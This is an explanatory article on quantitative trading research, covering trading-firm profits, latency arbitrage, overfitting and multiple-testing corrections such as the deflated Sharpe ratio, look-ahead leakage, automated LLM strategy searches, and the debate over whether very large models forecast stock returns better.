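A firm's profit also depends on how much money it puts at risk. Jane Street trades with its own capital and has also borrowed billions, which lets it take larger positions and wait longer for them to become profitable. A firm that doubles its positions with borrowed money will roughly double its profit if its forecasts are right, at least until its trades start to move prices. Its forecasts are no better than before, and it will also lose twice as much when they are wrong.

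Some of the trading revenue that firms report doesn't come from trading in the usual sense. Jane Street's stakes in private companies and funds added about $830 million to its trading revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Most of that came from a rise in the value of the AI company Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). Choosing Anthropic was a successful prediction, but it isn't evidence either way on whether machine learning can forecast market prices.

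Jane Street's results also show how hard it is to tell skill from risk while a trade is still going well. In July 2026, the firm lost roughly $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Much of the loss came from the same group of trades that had done exceptionally well in the second quarter, according to a company memo quoted by Wallstreetcn. Anyone looking only at the second quarter would probably have credited the whole gain to good forecasting. Even after the loss, Jane Street's trading revenue for the year to mid-August was above $40 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, so the rest of its business must have been extremely profitable.

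Finally, these firms are well known because they succeeded. Suppose 100 firms bet on better models and 100 on faster networks, and five of each become rich. Someone who studied only the five successful modelling firms might conclude that modelling was the better bet, even though 95% of the firms that tried it failed, the same share as for speed. To compare the two approaches, we would also need the results of the firms that closed, which are much harder to find.

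### Setting $5 billion against $114 billion

Crisil puts the combined revenue of non-bank trading firms in 2025 at $114 billion. About $30 billion came from market making and $84 billion from trading and investing the firms' own money. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from races on the London Stock Exchange to estimate latency arbitrage at $5 billion a year, which is only about 4% of the $114 billion. Their low and high estimates, $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion, are about 2% and 7%.

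This comparison is weak evidence that latency arbitrage is minor, because the two numbers come from different years. The $5 billion applies a rate measured in 2015 to 2018 trading volumes, while the revenue is from a record year. Revenue grew 45% that year, which implies that it was about $79 billion in 2024, and $5 billion would be 6% of that.

The estimate also covers only shares traded on exchanges, while the $114 billion includes revenue from futures, options, bonds and currencies, as well as gains on private investments. Nobody has measured the races in all these markets, and some may be worth more than those in shares. But latency arbitrage would make up half of the revenue only if the races in all markets together were worth about eleven times the estimate for shares. That seems unlikely, especially since some of the revenue comes from investments that don't involve races.

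As in the comparison with the Swedish firms, the race estimate includes prizes that fast firms take from each other, but these cancel out in the firms' combined revenue. Dividing the estimate by that revenue therefore overstates the share that comes from races.

Most importantly, latency arbitrage is only one way to make money from speed. A fast connection also helps a market maker cancel outdated offers and lets a firm use forecasts that would expire within milliseconds. The other 96% includes the income from these uses, mixed with income from forecasts that would have worked just as well on a slow connection.

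## Why do models trained on market data fit noise?

Models trained on market data are especially prone to overfitting because the random part of price movements is much larger than the predictable part. A researcher who tries enough models will also find one that did well on past data by luck.

### How market data differ from images and text

Next month's stock returns depend mostly on news that hasn't happened yet, whereas a photograph of a cat contains almost everything a model needs to recognise the cat. *Financial Machine Learning* (Kelly and Xiu, 2023) explains that competition removes much of what could be forecast, because investors trade on any expected price change until the price reflects it.

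*The Limits of Complexity* (2026) puts the signal-to-noise ratio of one set of stock returns at about 0.8%, compared with nearly 100% for image classification. The comparison is loose because the 0.8% is the average return (0.028%) divided by the standard deviation (3.49%), which doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast returns. But even the best machine learning models have an out-of-sample R² of only 1% to 2% for monthly returns, according to *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025).

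Coincidences can easily hide a signal that weak. Suppose a researcher fits an ordinary regression to 20 years of monthly returns using 20 signals, none of which predicts returns. The regression will appear to explain about 8% of the variation in returns, because its weights adjust to chance patterns in those 240 months. On new data, its R² will be around minus 9%.

The usual way to keep an image model from fitting noise is to collect more examples. Many financial data sets contain only a few hundred monthly observations, and they grow by one observation a month. Researchers also can't rerun the 2008 crisis with a different interest rate to see whether a pattern would have held.

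Even large data sets may contain little independent information. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, and a 21-day return that starts on Monday shares 20 of its days with one that starts on Tuesday. For *Does Regime-Gated Attention Help Stock Return Prediction?*, Sarkar (2026) assembled about 1.39 million daily records on 500 large American companies, but the last three years, reserved for the final test, contain only about 36 separate 21-day periods.

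Trading on a market pattern also weakens it, whereas a model that recognises cats has no effect on what cats look like. New regulations and technology change markets too, so some of the already scarce historical data may no longer be relevant.

Chen and colleagues argue that the true signal may be much stronger than forecasting scores suggest. A model trained on limited data picks up noise, which lowers its score even if returns are quite predictable. They derive a minimum for the R² that somebody who knew the true relationship could achieve:

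true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) ÷ (1 + L)

L measures how much noise from the training data gets into the forecasts, and researchers can calculate it from the signals alone. If a model's measured R² is minus 10% and L is 0.4, the true R² is at least 21%. For the American stock market as a whole, Chen and colleagues estimate that the true R² is at least 20%, although the measured R² of their own models was negative.

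By the formula given earlier, a monthly R² of 20% would give a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 from timing the market alone, which is hard to believe for such a closely studied market. The derivation assumes that the noise has the same distribution every month, but real markets have calm and turbulent periods. Even if the estimate is right, a trader can't use a relationship if the available data history is too short to detect it.

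### How long it takes to recognise a good strategy

To judge whether a strategy's profit could be luck, researchers usually calculate a t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error in that average). The traditional requirement is about 2. A single worthless strategy has roughly a one in 40 chance of doing that well. For a strategy's return above the risk-free rate, the t-statistic is approximately:

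t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 | Years to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

These are averages, so about half of all strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would still have a t-statistic below 2 after 16 years. A researcher would need about 32 years of data for an 80% chance of a t-statistic above 2. Using daily returns instead of monthly ones hardly helps, because the average return over a period depends on the strategy's starting and ending values, not on how often its value was recorded.

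Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tested a trend-following strategy on 39 exchange-traded funds. It gained 55% over nine years of data not used to design it, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.49 and its t-statistic only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period.

Fast traders can test their forecasts much sooner. In the earlier example of a firm that wins 51.5% of 11,000 independent bets a day, a single day's results have a t-statistic of about 3. A fund that makes a few bets a month may need decades to get equally strong evidence about its model, and by then the market will probably have changed.

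The formula also assumes that returns are independent and roughly normally distributed. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derive the error in a Sharpe ratio when volatile days come in clusters and extreme returns are common.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

All of this applies to a researcher who tests one strategy. Most researchers test many strategies and report the one that performed best, which is likely to have been lucky.

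If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its measured ratio over five years will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45. Testing one such strategy will seldom produce a ratio above 1, but testing 100 probably will. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best result we should expect from N independent, worthless strategies:

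expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1 ÷ √years) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the expression in square brackets is 2.53. Dividing by √5 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.13.

| Worthless strategies tested | Best Sharpe ratio on 1 year of data | On 5 years | On 20 years |
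|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

With five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 independent versions of a strategy should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of them works. A rule with seven on-or-off settings has 128 versions, though many will be similar.

Bailey and colleagues illustrated the danger with four years of artificial daily prices, which followed a random walk and so contained no pattern. They tried 8,800 combinations of which day of the month to open a position, how long to hold it, when to cut a loss, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other combinations gave a probability of less than 1% that the strategy was worthless. The formula would predict a ratio of 1.27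 from only about 100 independent trials, so many of the 8,800 combinations were near-duplicates.

On a pure random walk, choosing the strategy with the best backtest doesn't hurt later results, which average zero. But if a strategy's unusual gains tend to reverse, the one with the best backtest is likely to lose money afterward. In Bailey and colleagues' simulations of series with such reversals, the strategies that did best in the first half did worst in the second.

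### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials. It compares the winning strategy with the best result that luck would produce, instead of with zero, and also allows for returns that aren't normally distributed:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S² ÷ 4)]

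S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (a day, for example), and T is the number of periods. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. Φ converts the result into a probability. S₀ is the Sharpe ratio the best strategy would be expected to reach by luck alone. It equals the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, multiplied by the expression in square brackets from the previous formula.

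Gençay applied this to a search in which GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, composed about 100 trading strategies for large American stocks. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over the five years from 2017 to 2021. The search recorded 102 trials, so the expression in square brackets is about 2.54, and the trials' yearly Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The bar for luck was therefore 2.54 × 0.48, or about 1.21. If we ignore skewness and kurtosis and use yearly figures, the rest of the calculation is:

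(1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) = 0.86

The corrected result is below the usual requirement of 0.95, so the strategy fails. Without the correction, the result would be Φ(1.69 × √5), or more than 0.999. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

The 0.86 means that if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were exactly at the bar, its measured ratio would be below 1.69 about 86% of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of being good. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this confusion among five common errors, along with ignoring the number of trials and using too little data.

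The correction depends heavily on how many of the trials were independent. Gençay (2026) found in a later study of automated searches, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, that 100 trials contained only about six to eight independent series of returns. If the GPT-4.1 search had contained seven and the standard deviation were still 0.48, the bar would be 0.66 and the deflated ratio would be 0.99, a clear pass. But similar strategies have similar Sharpe ratios, which makes the measured standard deviation too small. Reducing only the number of trials would therefore set the bar too low.

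### How each way of testing a model can fail

Held-out data protect against overfitting only until the researcher uses them to choose a model. If someone tests 20 worthless models on the same held-out years and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Testing a model on a final holdout, changing it and testing it again has a similar effect. The researcher probably also remembers which stocks did well in the held-out years and so, even before running any test, may favour a model that would have picked them.

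Walk-forward testing imitates how a trader would use a model. For example, a researcher trains the model on data up to 2015 and tests it on 2016, then trains it on data up to 2016 and tests it on 2017, and so on. Each forecast uses only earlier data, but the test covers only one sequence of events. A researcher who compares many designs and keeps the one with the best walk-forward result must also correct that result for the number of designs tried.

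In Sarkar's experiment, the system that did better in the design tests did much worse on later data. Sarkar combined three machine learning models with two simple rules that buy recent losers, and made all the design decisions using walk-forward tests from 2016 to 2022. In those tests, the Sharpe ratio after costs was 0.59 for forecasts of 21-day returns and 0.39 for forecasts of 5-day returns. Before opening the data for 2023 to 2025, Sarkar recorded the 21-day system as the main one to test. In those years its information coefficient was 0.0003, practically zero, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.08. The 5-day system did almost as well as before, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.34.

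Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides the history into, say, ten blocks, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every block has been used for testing. With market data, information leaks between blocks. A 21-day return that starts just before a test block depends on prices inside the block, so a model trained on that return is trained partly on test data. Purging removes such training examples. An embargo also removes a stretch of training data just after the test block, because signals calculated there still use prices from the test block.

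Even with purging and embargoes, cross-validation often trains a model on data from years after the test period, which no trader could do. The model may be trained on the aftermath of a crisis and then tested on the crisis. Neither precaution corrects for the number of models tried.

A more elaborate version estimates how likely a search is to pick a strategy that does poorly on other data. The researcher divides the history into 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, the researcher finds the strategy that did best in those eight blocks and checks its rank in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which that strategy ranks in the bottom half.

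In Gençay's test on exchange-traded funds, this probability was 0.80, and the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on new data. But for the stock strategy with the Sharpe ratio of 1.69, the probability was only 0.01. That strategy's advantage had largely disappeared, but it still ranked well because most other candidates lost money.

Another approach is to require stronger evidence. By 2014, researchers had published hundreds of factors, which are characteristics of stocks, such as a low price relative to profits, that seem to explain differences in their returns. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argue in *... and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2014) that it therefore makes no sense to require a t-statistic of only 2 for a new factor. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao recommend at least 3 in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?* (2026), using a method that doesn't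 require knowing how many tests researchers have run.

A higher threshold also rejects more real signals. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 candidate signals are real, and their t-statistics average 3.

| Required t-statistic | Real signals accepted | Worthless signals accepted | Share of accepted signals that are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 22 | 34% |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 5% |

Raising the required t-statistic to 3 removes almost all the worthless signals but also half of the real ones. A large enough search can still find a worthless strategy that passes, since the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies has an expected t-statistic of 3.26.

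Pre-registration removes the need to guess how many trials there were, because the researcher writes down the exact strategy and test before seeing the results. A single pre-registered strategy counts as one trial, so the deflated Sharpe ratio hardly penalises it. But a strategy registered today and tested on old data is not really a first attempt, because the idea probably came from other people's searches of the same history.

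Testing only on future data solves that problem but takes a long time. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later. But over six months, even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.7. Sarkar's three-year holdout was also too short to show whether the 21-day system failed because the market had changed or because its earlier success was luck.

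### Information from the future

Look-ahead leakage happens when a test uses information that a trader would not have had at the time. It is easy to introduce by accident because most databases describe the past as people understand it now.

| Source of the leak | How it distorts the test |
|---|---|
| Accounts dated by the end of the financial period | The model trades in January on December profits that the company published in March |
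| Restated accounts | Corrected figures have replaced the ones that investors saw |
| A list of companies that exist today | The test leaves out those that went bankrupt, which is called survivorship bias |
| Today's index members | The model buys companies before the growth that got them into the index |
| Prices adjusted for later share splits | A $100 share appears to have cost $10, so a rule that buys cheap shares picks companies that later did well |
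| Closing prices | The model uses the closing price to make a decision and then buys at that same price |
| Scaling with the whole data set | The average or range used to scale a signal includes the test period |
| Overlapping returns | Some of the returns used for training end inside the test period |

To see whether statistical corrections would catch a leak, Gençay gave a strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value. The holdout and the correction both failed to catch the leak because it was present in all the data. A ratio of 51.5 is high enough to raise suspicion, but a smaller leak that raises a ratio from 0.3 to 0.8 would look like a good discovery.

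Sarkar checked for leaks of future data by cutting off the data at random dates, recalculating every signal, and confirming that each matched its value when the later data were available. This check finds formulas that use future prices, but it can't find errors in the database itself, and Sarkar's data left out companies that had dropped out of the S&P 500 before 2026. Language models can introduce another kind of leak, because the text they were trained on may describe what happened next.

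### Do published predictors replicate?

Most published predictors of stock returns seem to replicate, though we might expect most to be false if selection bias were as strong as these calculations suggest. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen examined 153 factors in 93 countries and found that most replicated, according to the literature review in Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026). Chen and Zimmermann's *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* rebuilt 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers and found that 98% had t-statistics above 1.96.

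These studies define replication differently. Chen and Zimmermann tried to reproduce the original results by following the original methods closely. Their success rules out widespread coding errors and invented results, but not luck, because repeating a calculation also reproduces any coincidence in the original data. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also used data from other countries and estimated all the factors together, so that evidence about one factor informed the estimates for similar ones. This is a stronger test, though world markets move together, so they don't provide 93 independent samples.

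Harvey, Liu and Zhu ask whether the original evidence was strong enough, given everything else researchers had tried. A factor can fail this test and still be real.

The size of the effect matters as well as whether it exists. A 2022 study by Falck and colleagues, covered in Liu's review, found that returns fell by about 43% after publication, mostly because of overfitting. Suppose a predictor has a published Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and a true ratio 43% lower, at 0.34. Its expected t-statistic would be 2.2 on 40 years of new data, which would probably count as a successful replication, but 1.1 on ten years, which would probably count as a failure.

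A predictor's returns can fall after publication even if the original finding was right. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) discusses work by McLean and Pontiff, who found that returns were lower after the end of the original sample and lower still after publication. The decline before publication is more likely to come from overfitting, since few investors know about the predictor yet. The further decline afterwards is consistent with investors trading on the pattern and so reducing its returns.

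The evidence suggests that many published predictors are real but weaker than the original papers reported. Luck is an especially poor explanation for the strongest ones. A worthless strategy has about a one in 3.5 million chance of reaching a t-statistic of 5, so researchers would have had to try millions of strategies to get even a few such results by luck. A few dozen unreported trials would be enough to produce a predictor with a t-statistic of 2.1.

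### Automated strategy search

AI systems can now propose a strategy, test it, read the result and try again without human help. In Gençay's later study, a search of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic. At the lower price, 10,000 candidates would cost about $180. If all 10,000 strategies were independent and worthless, the best would still have an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.73 on five years of data.

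The study ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each. In 16 of them, the system reported whichever strategy had the best backtest, so every search produced one. In the other 37, a candidate had to beat a threshold that accounted for luck across the search's own trials, and 36 of those searches found no acceptable strategy.

In all 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio on held-out data included zero. This doesn't prove that the strategies were worthless, because most of the tests used only four years of held-out data, which is usually too short to confirm a true Sharpe ratio below 1. The one strategy that passed had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

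The correction may therefore reject some strategies that work. In the earlier study, Gençay repeated a smaller search five times, and all five runs produced the same kind of strategy, which buys or sells after sudden increases in volatility. All five made money on the held-out data, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, yet none had passed the deflated Sharpe test. They may exploit a real pattern, but holding all the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 over the same period.

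Automation makes part of the problem easier because software can record every strategy it tests, whereas a human researcher rarely remembers every chart they examined or idea they abandoned. The record is still incomplete if someone runs the search ten times and reports only the best run.

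## Do larger models forecast returns better?

Neural networks have forecast the returns of individual stocks better than simpler models, although trading costs take much of the gain. Researchers disagree about whether far larger models do better still. The best-known evidence comes from forecasts of the whole US stock market, where a model with 12,000 parameters and only 12 months of training data seemed to time its purchases well. Later studies suggest it was mostly following recent market trends.

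### Neural networks and individual stocks

Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020) compared several kinds of model on the same US stocks. The models forecast each stock's return over the next month from inputs that included 94 characteristics of the company, such as its size and recent returns. Tree-based models and neural networks did best, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.33% to 0.40%, measured against a forecast of zero. Adding hidden layers (the layers of computation between the inputs and the forecast) made the neural networks more accurate up to three layers and less accurate beyond that.

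A portfolio that bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the 10% with the lowest had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.35 despite the low R², because it spread its money over many stocks.

That figure leaves out trading costs. According to Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, one of the network-based portfolios had an average turnover of more than 100% a month. If trading cost 0.2% per unit of turnover, it would take at least 2.4 percentage points a year off the return. The study also used all 94 characteristics from the start, although researchers discovered some of them only later, so the models had the benefit of hindsight. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues found that standard machine learning forecasts relied heavily on small stocks, and that trading costs wiped out a very large investor's gains.

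Gu, Kelly and Xiu's networks had more than 30,000 parameters, according to *The Virtue of Complexity*, a 2025 presentation by Bryan Kelly of Yale University and the fund manager AQR. But the networks had far more observations than parameters. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou used up to 1,000 parameters for every observation.

### From 15 predictors to 12,000

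Their study forecast the monthly return on the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. It used 15 standard predictors, including the ratio of dividends to prices, inflation, several interest rates and the previous month's return. To build larger models, the researchers turned these into random Fourier features, which are random mixtures of the predictors passed through a wave-shaped function:

feature = sin(w₁ × predictor 1 + w₂ × predictor 2 + … + w₁₅ × predictor 15)

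A computer draws the weights w at random and never adjusts them. With two predictors, at 0.5 and −1.2, and random weights of 1.1 and 0.3, the sum is 0.19 and the feature is sin(0.19), or about 0.19. Weights of −0.7 and 2.0 would give sin(−2.75), or about −0.38. Drawing 12,000 sets of weights produces 12,000 features. These add no new information about the economy, but they let a regression approximate curved relationships, for example if inflation lowers returns only when interest rates are already high. The result is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is fitted to the data.

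With 12 monthly returns and 12,000 features, infinitely many sets of regression weights fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression chooses the set that minimises this quantity:

average squared error + z × sum of squared weights

A higher penalty, z, pulls the weights towards zero. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit as z approaches zero, and it gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the training data cover one month, in which the return was 2% and two features both equalled 1. Weights of 5 and −3 fit perfectly, as do 2 and 0, but ridgeless regression gives 1 and 1. With z = 2, ridge regression gives 0.5 and 0.5, and so forecasts 1% for the same feature values.

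### Double descent

In ridgeless regression, a model's error on new data falls as it gains its first few parameters, rises to a peak when there are as many parameters as observations, and then falls again. Statisticians call this double descent. The traditional account of overfitting includes only the first fall and the rise. At the peak, only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and it usually contains large weights that produce wild forecasts. Beyond the peak, each additional feature adds more ways to fit the data perfectly, so the smallest weights that do so get smaller. In the example, a single feature needs a weight of 2 to match the return, while four features that all equal 1 need only 0.5 each.

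The critics of Kelly, Malamud and Zhou accept all this. But double descent also happens when there is nothing to learn, as Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain. Suppose none of the features has any predictive power. If γ is the number of parameters per observation and σ² is the variance of returns, the error that ridgeless regression adds to the unavoidable noise is:

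added error = σ² ÷ (γ − 1), when γ is above 1

When γ is below 1, the added error is σ² × γ ÷ (1 − γ). This follows from a more general formula in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025). Both results assume large samples and unrelated features.

| Parameters per observation | Added error, relative to the noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 900% |
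| 1.1 | 1,000% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

With 1,000 parameters per observation, this worthless model is almost as accurate as the best possible forecast, because its weights are so small that its forecasts are close to zero. A falling error therefore doesn't show whether a model has found a signal, which is the question in dispute.

### What the 12,000-feature model earned

For each month, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou fitted their models to the previous 12 months of data and used the forecast to set the size of a position in the market. A forecast of 2% meant holding twice as much as a forecast of 1%, and a negative forecast meant selling short. They varied the number of features from 1 to 12,000 and the penalty by a factor of a million.

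The strategy's volatility jumped at around 12 features and then fell as more were added, while its average return kept rising. The most complex models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, lower than the 0.51 that Guo and colleagues report for holding the market from 1931 to 2020. But the strategy and the market did well at different times. The part of the strategy's return that the market doesn't explain had a t-statistic of 2.9 and an information ratio of about 0.3. An investor who combined the strategy with the market in the best proportions would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.59, before costs.

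The study also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, so a small model will leave part of it out. More features give a better approximation, and with enough shrinkage this benefit outweighs the added estimation error from having more weights. Kelly advises using as many features as the computer can handle, but not adding predictors that have no plausible connection to returns. The argument depends on the model being incomplete. In theory, if a model already contains every relevant signal, its Sharpe ratio tends to fall as complexity rises, as 양 (2025) explains in *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation at Seoul National University.

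Johnsen (2024) emphasises in *Complexity Is a Virtue in Return Prediction* that some of the profitable models had an R² far below zero. This is possible because a forecast can have the right direction and the wrong size. If the market rises by 1% one month and falls by 1% the next, forecasts of 5% and −5% have 16 times the squared error of forecasts of zero, but a trader who followed the first pair would make money in both months.

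Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) report in *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* that performance generally increased with model size in every asset class they studied. But if the critics' explanation of the market forecasts is right, it could also explain the pattern in other asset classes.

### A weighted average of 12 returns

Most of the 15 predictors change slowly. The dividend-price ratio may barely move in a year, and economists usually assume that they need decades of data to learn how it relates to returns. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago argues that the large model doesn't overturn this assumption, because it learns almost nothing from its 12 months of data.

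His argument starts from a general fact about ridgeless regression. When there are more features than observations, the forecast is always a weighted average of the training returns (though the weights need not add up to 1):

forecast = a₁ × last month's return + a₂ × the return two months ago + … + a₁₂ × the return 12 months ago

The weights depend on how closely the predictors' current values resemble their values just before each of those returns. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is about exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values. The similarity is 0.84 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.49 at a distance of 0.6. The weights also depend on how similar the training months are to each other.

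The model forecasts by averaging past returns, giving the most weight to those that followed periods when dividends, inflation and interest rates looked much as they do today. This would be sensible with a century of data, but with only 12 months, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, so recent returns get the largest weights. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that the market's recent direction will continue. When the predictors become volatile, every past month looks less similar to the present, so all the weights shrink and the model takes a smaller position. Nagel calls this combination volatility-timed momentum.

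He imitates the model with a simple rule. Last month's return gets a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and the rule divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. Suppose the market has risen by 2% in each of the last six months, after falling by 1% in each of the six before that. The weighted average is:

(57/78 × 2%) − (21/78 × 1%) = 1.2%

If the gains had come first and the losses second, it would be −0.2%, although the plain average is 0.5% in both cases. If the variance of the predictors doubles, the position halves.

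In Nagel's tests, this rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. His figure for the large model is a little lower than the original because he didn't divide returns by their recent volatility, a step that can make returns look slightly predictable when they aren't. The simple rule accounted for about two-thirds of the large model's return beyond the market's, and the remaining third was not statistically significant. Both strategies made almost all of these extra gains before 1980.

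Kelly, Malamud and Zhou noticed that their strategy reduced its holdings before recessions, and concluded that it had learned to do so. Nagel argues that the strategy cuts its position whenever the predictors become volatile, which tends to happen around recessions.

### Tests with artificial data

To check whether the model had learned that trends continue, Nagel added random movements to the market's returns, each of which partly reversed over the next two months. Following trends now lost money. The large model still followed them, and its information ratio was −0.19. The loss is statistically uncertain, with a t-statistic of −1.8, but we would expect the model's behaviour from the formula, since the weights come from the predictors and hardly change when the returns do.

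Kelly and Malamud had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. According to 양's summary, they said it was natural for the model to miss the new pattern, because Nagel had changed the returns without changing the predictors. They also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but had no connection to returns. The model's forecasting power disappeared, which suggests that the real predictors contained useful information.

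Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing. He repeated the test with predictors that kept the size of every monthly change in the real ones but randomized its direction. This should destroy most of the predictors' information about future returns, yet the model's information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. The sizes of the changes, which Nagel preserved, may still carry real information about returns. But a model that had learned from whether interest rates or dividends were rising or falling should have done much worse.

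Nagel also calculated how much any regression could learn from so little data. Twelve observations provide information about only 12 combinations of the 12,000 weights. Under the assumptions that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou used to illustrate their theory, the highest expected yearly Sharpe ratio for a ridgeless model of this size is about 0.02. Even if returns contained no noise, it would be about 0.10. The reported ratio of 0.4 must therefore have come mostly from something other than learning, unless the true relationship is much simpler than the size of the model suggests.

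### Averaging the models first

Because the features are random, two models with the same number of features give different forecasts. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou repeated the procedure 1,000 times, measured the performance of each version and averaged the results. In his re-examination, *Simplified* (2025), Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts first and then measured the performance of the combined forecast. Nagel reports that the advantage of larger models then disappeared.

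The order matters most for small models, which vary a lot from one random draw to the next. Suppose 100 small models each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.1, and the profits of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The average of their Sharpe ratios is 0.1, but an investor who used their average forecast would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, because by the formula given earlier, the 100 models diversify risk as well as about nine independent ones. Large models with thousands of features are nearly identical, so averaging them changes little.

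In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply to Buncic that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. They call this the "virtue of ensemble complexity". The point is reasonable, because 1,000 models with 12 features each use 12,000 features between them, but it weakens the case for fitting one very large regression.

Buncic also added an intercept, a constant that the regression includes in every forecast. Coqueret and Laguerre report that performance then fell as models grew, reversing the original pattern, and that the small models had much higher Sharpe ratios than the large ones had in the original study. Kelly and Malamud answer that they left out the intercept because, with only 12 months of data, it mostly captures the market's recent trend. They also say that the simple models have higher Sharpe ratios but much lower information ratios,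 which means these models add less for an investor who already holds the market.

Cartea, Jin and Shi make a separate criticism, that adding features can add more noise than signal if the economic data used as predictors are inaccurate. Kelly and Malamud reply that enough artificial noise would ruin any model, and that the results on real data suggest adding features helps.

### How complex is a model with 12,000 parameters?

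Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their original theory and results, a position they kept when they revised the reply in November 2025. They distinguish between nominal complexity, the number of parameters, and effective complexity, which is how flexible the model remains after shrinkage. Guo and colleagues use a standard measure of the latter, called effective degrees of freedom. For a ridge regression with an intercept, it is:

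effective degrees of freedom = 1 + the sum of v ÷ (v + z) over all directions

Each direction is a combination of features, v is how much that combination varies in the training data, and z is the penalty. A direction with v = 4 counts as 0.8 of a parameter when z is 1 but only 0.04 when z is 100. A model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty has about one effective degree of freedom, the intercept, while an ordinary regression on 15 predictors has 16. With only 12 training months, the total can't exceed 12, however many features the model has.

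This supports Kelly and Malamud on one point, that critics can't assume a model will overfit badly just because it has 12,000 parameters. But such a model may be behaving like a very simple one, so its good results may not be evidence that complexity helps.

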